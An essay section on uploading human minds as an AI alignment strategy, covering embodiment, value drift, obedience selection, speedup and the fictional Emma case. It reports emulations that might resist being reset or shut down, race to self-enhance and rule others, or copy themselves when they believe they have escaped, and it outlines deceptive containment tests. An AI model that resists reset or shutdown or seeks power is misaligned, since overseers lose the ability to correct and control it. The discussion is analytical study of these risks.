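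### The body an emulation needs

Embodied cognition raises an objection to using emulated humans, because a copied brain has lost its body. *Mind-upload. The ultimate challenge to the embodied mind theory* (2017) calls uploading the apparent "archenemy" of the view that a mind can't exist without a body, but adds that it isn't obvious why the two should be incompatible. Giving the copy a new body is one way to reconcile them.

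Linssen and Lemmens (2016), in *Embodiment in Whole-Brain Emulation and its Implications for Death Anxiety*, argue that an emulated brain would have to have a body. Many parts of the brain contain maps, in which neighbouring places in the brain correspond to neighbouring places on the body or in the field of view. These maps exist even in frontal regions involved in planning and judgement, so an engineer couldn't separate the part of the brain that thinks from the part that handles the body. In their view, uploading can only replace one body with another.

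Sandberg and Bostrom's design includes a simulated body. One program runs the brain, a second simulates the body by turning the brain's commands into movements and sending back sensations, and a third simulates the surroundings. A robot could replace the simulated body and surroundings. An emulation might also manage briefly with almost no body.

| Design | What it would have to reproduce | What would still be different |
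|---|---|---|
| No body | Enough sensory input to keep the brain working, and the hormones and nutrients that normally reach it | The copy could not move, touch anything or look after itself |
| Simulated body | Movement, touch, hunger, pain and tiredness, plus a world to live in | Designers would decide when the body got hungry, hurt or aged |
| Robot body | Limbs and senses that a human brain can use, plus the body chemistry that a robot lacks | The robot would need charging and repairs, not food and sleep |

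An emulation with no body would soon develop problems with thinking and perception. Sandberg and Bostrom cite research from the 1960s in which people deprived of sensation or movement developed such problems within days. An emulation running at 1,000 times normal speed would experience three days in just over four minutes.

Simulating a body would take little computing power compared with simulating the brain. The human spinal cord has only about 13.5 million neurons, so copying it would add almost no work. If engineers used a generic spinal cord instead, the copy might be paralysed for what felt like months while it relearned how to move. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that body chemistry involves 2,000 to 2,500 small molecules, most of which take at least a second to change. They call such a model "relatively simple", referring to the computing involved, but finding out how each substance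 affects a person's moods and motives could be much harder. By 2008, researchers already knew of more than 200 chemicals that adjust the activity of neurons.

The emulation could control a robot body by radio from a distant computer. If the robot fell off a cliff, the person would need a new one but wouldn't die, so the robot would not be vulnerable in the way Damasio has in mind. Engineers could make a low battery feel like hunger, but they would have to design that connection. *The Implausibility of Transmigrating Human Consciousness into a Machine Body* argues that the robot would need most of a human body's abilities and limitations, including hormones and pain, for the resulting mind to be recognisably human.

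That standard is probably too strict for values, at least to begin with. A copied adult would still have decades of memories of hunger and injury. People born unable to feel pain still care about pain in others, and someone who had been able to feel it for forty years would have a better basis for caring. People also keep their characters when a spinal injury cuts the brain off from much of the body. But paralysed people still digest food, release stress hormones and get tired, so their experience doesn't show what would happen if these processes stopped.

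Hormones look like the most serious omission. An adult whose thyroid gland stops working can become listless and depressed, and a daily hormone pill often restores their interest in life. A copy with the wrong level of one simulated hormone might likewise remember everyone it loved but make little effort to help them. Engineers who knew about this could measure the original person's levels and reproduce them, which is easier than working out good levels from scratch.

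Linssen and Lemmens argue that awareness of death drives people to leave something behind, such as a discovery or a work of art, and that emulated humans would still be anxious about dying. Their data could be deleted, and a backup would restore them only as they were when it was made. They might still worry less about old age than people do, and nobody knows whether they would remain as patient with those who grow old and forgetful.

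Reproducing every human weakness would also have drawbacks. Simulated pain might hurt as much as any other pain, so an engineer who could switch it off would need a good reason to leave it on. The body's appearance could also affect how an emulated person behaves. Linssen and Lemmens cite virtual-reality experiments in which people changed their behaviour to match their avatars' appearance. Some caution is warranted, because similar research on disgust and posture has replicated poorly.

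Embodied cognition therefore gives little reason to think that a good copy would lose its values as soon as it woke up, but better reason to doubt that they would last. If hunger, affection and tiredness help maintain a person's character, a copy without them might change slowly, and tests in its first week could miss this.

### Values, identity and consciousness

Discussions of uploading often turn into arguments about whether the copy would be the person who was scanned. *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues, 2025) reports the opinions of 22 people who work on preserving bodies or brains for future revival. They considered emulation the revival method likely to be developed first, but disagreed about whether it would revive anyone.

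Whether a copy is the same person as the original matters to someone who hopes to survive death, but mostly doesn't matter to someone who wants a safe AI. If a firefighter's copy would take the same risks to save strangers, it has her concern for strangers whether it is the same woman, a sort of twin, or someone new. The copy could also be the same person but have different values, as people sometimes do after a religious conversion or a brain injury.

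Identity matters for values that refer to oneself. The LessWrong author wants to solve mathematical problems for the next ten thousand years, and wouldn't be satisfied if someone else solved them instead. If a mother were copied, she and her copy might both want to live with her daughter, and their love for the child could bring them into conflict. Values such as wanting fewer people to starve are easier to copy safely, because the original and the copy can both pursue them without getting in each other's way.

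Consciousness is also a separate question, although one argument ties it to values. A reader commenting on *J. Phil. Critique of Ems*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, reconstructs the argument roughly as follows. There is evidence that people experience more than they can report, which would mean that experience depends on more than the brain's wiring. Attraction and aversion require experience, so a copy of the wiring alone would have nothing to motivate it.

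Even if every step of the argument is right, its conclusion applies only to copies that reproduce nothing but the brain's wiring. A lack of motives would also show in behavior, since a copy without them would not get up to comfort a crying child. A copy that reliably did so would have a motive in the sense that matters for other people's safety. Whether the copy is conscious matters much more for how people ought to treat it than for whether it is safe.

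### Humans are not aligned with one another

Copying a person's values is useful to everyone else only if those values are good. *3. Uploading*, part of a LessWrong series on AI and ethics, points out that people have locks and police because they can't rely on one another to behave. Having human desires is very different from wanting other people to get what they desire. Joseph Stalin had human desires, and a copy of him would have had them too.

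The post argues that choosing a better person to emulate would not make uploading safe, because even very good people would be unsafe with enough power. A truly aligned agent would value its own survival only as a way to keep helping, and few people are like that, even among devoted parents. People also keep one another honest partly because they have similar abilities, but an emulation that could think faster, copy itself and improve its own mind might escape those limits. The post predicts a race in which whoever enhances themselves fastest ends up ruling everyone else, including the other emulations, and argues that uploading is more dangerous than AI.

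That last judgement seems too pessimistic. The author admits that the autocrats of history may be a biased sample, since people who seek absolute power are unlikely to be typical. Most humans also have a conscience and some sense of fairness, so even a selfish emulation would probably be less alien than a machine whose only goal was to count sand. It might also be possible to upload many people with different loyalties and let none enhance themselves without the others' agreement. This arrangement could fail, but people have some experience of sharing power.

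*Alignment as uploading with more steps* largely accepts the objection. It rejects the idea of "human values" as a single thing and aims only to align one AI with one person. Uploading can do no more than that. The hardest decision becomes whom to copy rather than how to describe good values, and the people who can pay for the first upload might well choose themselves.

### Copying and editing

Linssen and Lemmens quote Sandberg's warning that emulations are "extremely vulnerable by default", because anyone with access to the computer could erase, alter or secretly copy their minds. An emulation of an honest person would be a poor safeguard if its owner could make it dishonest.

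A commenter on *3. Uploading* sees editing as an advantage and suggests that, in an emergency, researchers might take an emulation and edit, monitor and control it. The commenter expects the result to be far better aligned than a less familiar artificial neural network, because neuroscientists know a good deal about the brain and could read and change every part of an emulation. The commenter calls the idea "pretty dystopian" but would accept it if humanity's survival were at stake. Editing would also give up the main attraction of uploading, because an engineer who edits a person's motives has to decide what they should be, just like an engineer who trains an ordinary AI.

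Owners could also get a mostly obedient workforce without editing any emulations, by copying the ones that already obey. Suppose a company starts with 100 emulations, of which 99 sometimes refuse orders on moral grounds and one never does. If the company doubles the number of obedient copies every month and leaves the others alone, after ten months it has 1,024 obedient copies and 99 emulations that sometimes refuse. About 91% of the workforce will then do whatever they are told.

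The economist Robin Hanson expects something similar to happen for commercial reasons. According to the Foresight Institute's summary of his talk, most emulations would be copies of the most productive humans and would work long hours for subsistence wages. Productive people aren't necessarily obedient or unkind, but nobody would be selecting them for kindness. At the 2024 workshop, Maria Avramidou used evolutionary theory to argue that emulations should start with human values, but that these values could drift because the emulations that did well in their environment would spread. She added that people could shape the environment so that emulations benefited from cooperating with humans.

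*3. Uploading* describes one such rule, under which an emulation would inherit the vote and legal rights of the person it came from, and all copies of that person would have to share them. A politician then couldn't win an election by making a million copies of himself. The rule would do less to restrain a company that owned a million obedient emulated workers, because they could be powerful without voting.

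### A thousand years in one year

An emulation running at 1,000 times normal speed would live through 122 years, the longest well-documented human lifespan, in about 45 days. After that, human lives would provide no evidence about whether it would remain kind or even sane.

An emulation running a thousand times faster than a human brain would experience a five-second remark from a friend with an ordinary body as lasting 83 minutes. It would probably spend nearly all its time with other emulations and come to share their outlook. A robot body would also seem slow, with a one-second arm movement appearing to take almost 17 minutes. An emulation that lived through a robot would therefore have to run at close to human speed, which could make that design safer but less profitable.

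*Alignment as uploading with more steps* accepts that running a copy of a person 10,000 times faster than its surroundings could drive it insane, but its author thinks competent engineers would avoid this. The author worries more about gradual drift, because a copy made once would keep diverging from the original person and would have to continually study them to remember what they wanted.

Engineers could limit drift by running many copies briefly. If 10,000 copies each worked for one subjective week, together they would do about 192 years of work, and none would have much time to change. But the engineers would then have to shut the copies down or reset them to the start of the week. A copy that had made a friend or changed its mind about something might resist losing that week.

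### Dangerous halfway points

Research on emulation could produce dangerous AI before it produces an emulated person. Researchers would probably learn to copy parts of the brain, or some of its methods, such as the way neurons change when people learn, before they could copy a whole human mind. AI companies would be very good at using those methods to build more powerful systems. A system could learn the way humans do without having human sympathy, so every stage except the last might make AI more powerful without making it kinder.

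Gaps in the data could make this worse. A team that cannot measure how neurons change over several hours might instead train artificial neurons to do something useful. The resulting mind could behave like the original person for thirty seconds but become steadily less human over the next day. It might also be more capable than a faithful copy, which would make the mistake harder to notice and more tempting to keep.

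The Foresight Institute reports no consensus on the worry that this research could speed up AI without making it safer. The basic methods would probably leak even if a project tried to keep its results secret, because it would need hundreds of specialists over many years. Mapping the brain's wiring seems less risky than studying how it learns, because a map doesn't show how the brain learns. AI has also advanced very quickly while borrowing little from recent neuroscience, and a partial emulation is likely to do less harm if AI companies have little need for the brain's methods.

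But rapid progress in AI makes the first of the Foresight Institute's three conditions harder to meet. At the 2023 workshop, Robert McIntyre of the company Nectome discussed the possibility of uploading a human within five years. More than three years later, nobody has emulated a mouse. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, think detailed human emulations may be decades away, if they are possible at all. Meanwhile, the length of the tasks that AI models can complete has been doubling every few months by METR's measure.

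Jacob Cannell told the 2023 workshop that emulation would make economic sense only if it cost no more than AI built in the ordinary way. Advanced AI might do much of the research and bring the cost down, but the emulations would then arrive too late to make that AI safe. They could still help if governments paused the most dangerous AI research for long enough. People would have to defend that pause for decades, and the emulations might be most useful for deciding how to end it.

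### Emma

Bradley and Saad imagine a world with such a pause. After AI causes several disasters in the 2030s, governments ban the most advanced models, and by 2080 a company called OpenMind is trying to emulate a human brain instead. Its first emulation, Emma, combines scans of thousands of volunteers. At first her mind barely works. After the equivalent of several million years of processing, she is in something like a dream or a psychosis, and after roughly another million she can think clearly.

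OpenMind then has to make sure that she is safe. It lets her believe that she has escaped and watches whether she copies herself or attacks anyone. When she makes a bad choice, the company erases her memory, adjusts her brain and tries again. It puts her through betrayal and bereavement to see whether her loyalty survives. For office work, it often resets her to a moment when she thinks she has just come back from holiday. This stage takes about 10 million subjective years, in just under two calendar years, and tests on groups of copies take another 10 billion. The numbers are fiction, but Bradley and Saad based the methods on ones that AI researchers already use or discuss. They list ten ways in which OpenMind plausibly wrongs her:

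| Wrong | What OpenMind does |
|---|---|
| Creation | Brings her into existence to be useful, knowing how it will treat her |
| Destruction | Deletes many copies, most of which threaten nobody |
| Suffering | Uses stress and fear to discourage unwanted thoughts |
| Deception | Hides from her whether a situation is real |
| Brainwashing | Removes beliefs such as that humans shouldn't dominate AI |
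| Surveillance | Monitors her thoughts without her consent |
| Exploitation | Sells her work and pays her nothing |
| Confinement | Stops her from leaving, though she has done nothing wrong |
| Stunting | Limits her abilities and her capacity to change her own values |
| Disenfranchisement | Gives her no say in the rules she lives under |

They add that an emulation with an unusual mind might suffer in ways no human could imagine, so avoiding these ten wrongs might not be enough.

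A supporter of uploading could object that Emma is a bad example because she is an average of thousands of people, while the argument for uploading concerns a faithful copy of one decent person. Such a copy would not need millions of years of adjustment to become sane, and its makers would have less reason to reshape its values. This is a fair reply to the worst parts of the story. But the first attempts to copy anyone would probably go wrong, and some of the failed copies might be conscious and in distress. Even a copy that seemed perfect would need testing. To find out whether it would abuse power, engineers would have to deceive it into believing it had power, and confine it in case it failed the test.

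Bradley and Saad argue that OpenMind couldn't justify harming Emma by also giving her a great deal of pleasure. They borrow an example from the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, who notes that having once helped a colleague get a pay rise wouldn't justify punching her. Pleasure for a later copy of Emma also does nothing for an earlier copy that OpenMind has deleted. If OpenMind said that a less scrupulous rival would otherwise get there first, every rival could use the same excuse, and this would help create a race between them.

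Engineers could also try to make Emma want to serve. Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza imagine Sun Probe, a conscious spacecraft designed to find its greatest joy in plunging into the Sun to collect data. Some people may find nothing wrong with creating Sun Probe, but engineers can't build Emma with the right wishes from the start. They would have to instil those wishes through the same process that the wishes are meant to excuse. Her agreement at the end could not count as consent to what happened before she was able to agree. It would hardly be informed consent either, since the tests depend on deceiving her.

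Bradley and Saad conclude that developers should delay creating such minds until they have answers to these problems, though they don't claim that aligning an emulation ethically is impossible. A volunteer could ease the problems by giving informed consent to the tests before the scan. But people who volunteer for medical experiments can normally withdraw at any time, and a copy with the same right might use it immediately. The engineers would then have to release an emulation they hadn't finished testing, keep it confined, or switch it off.
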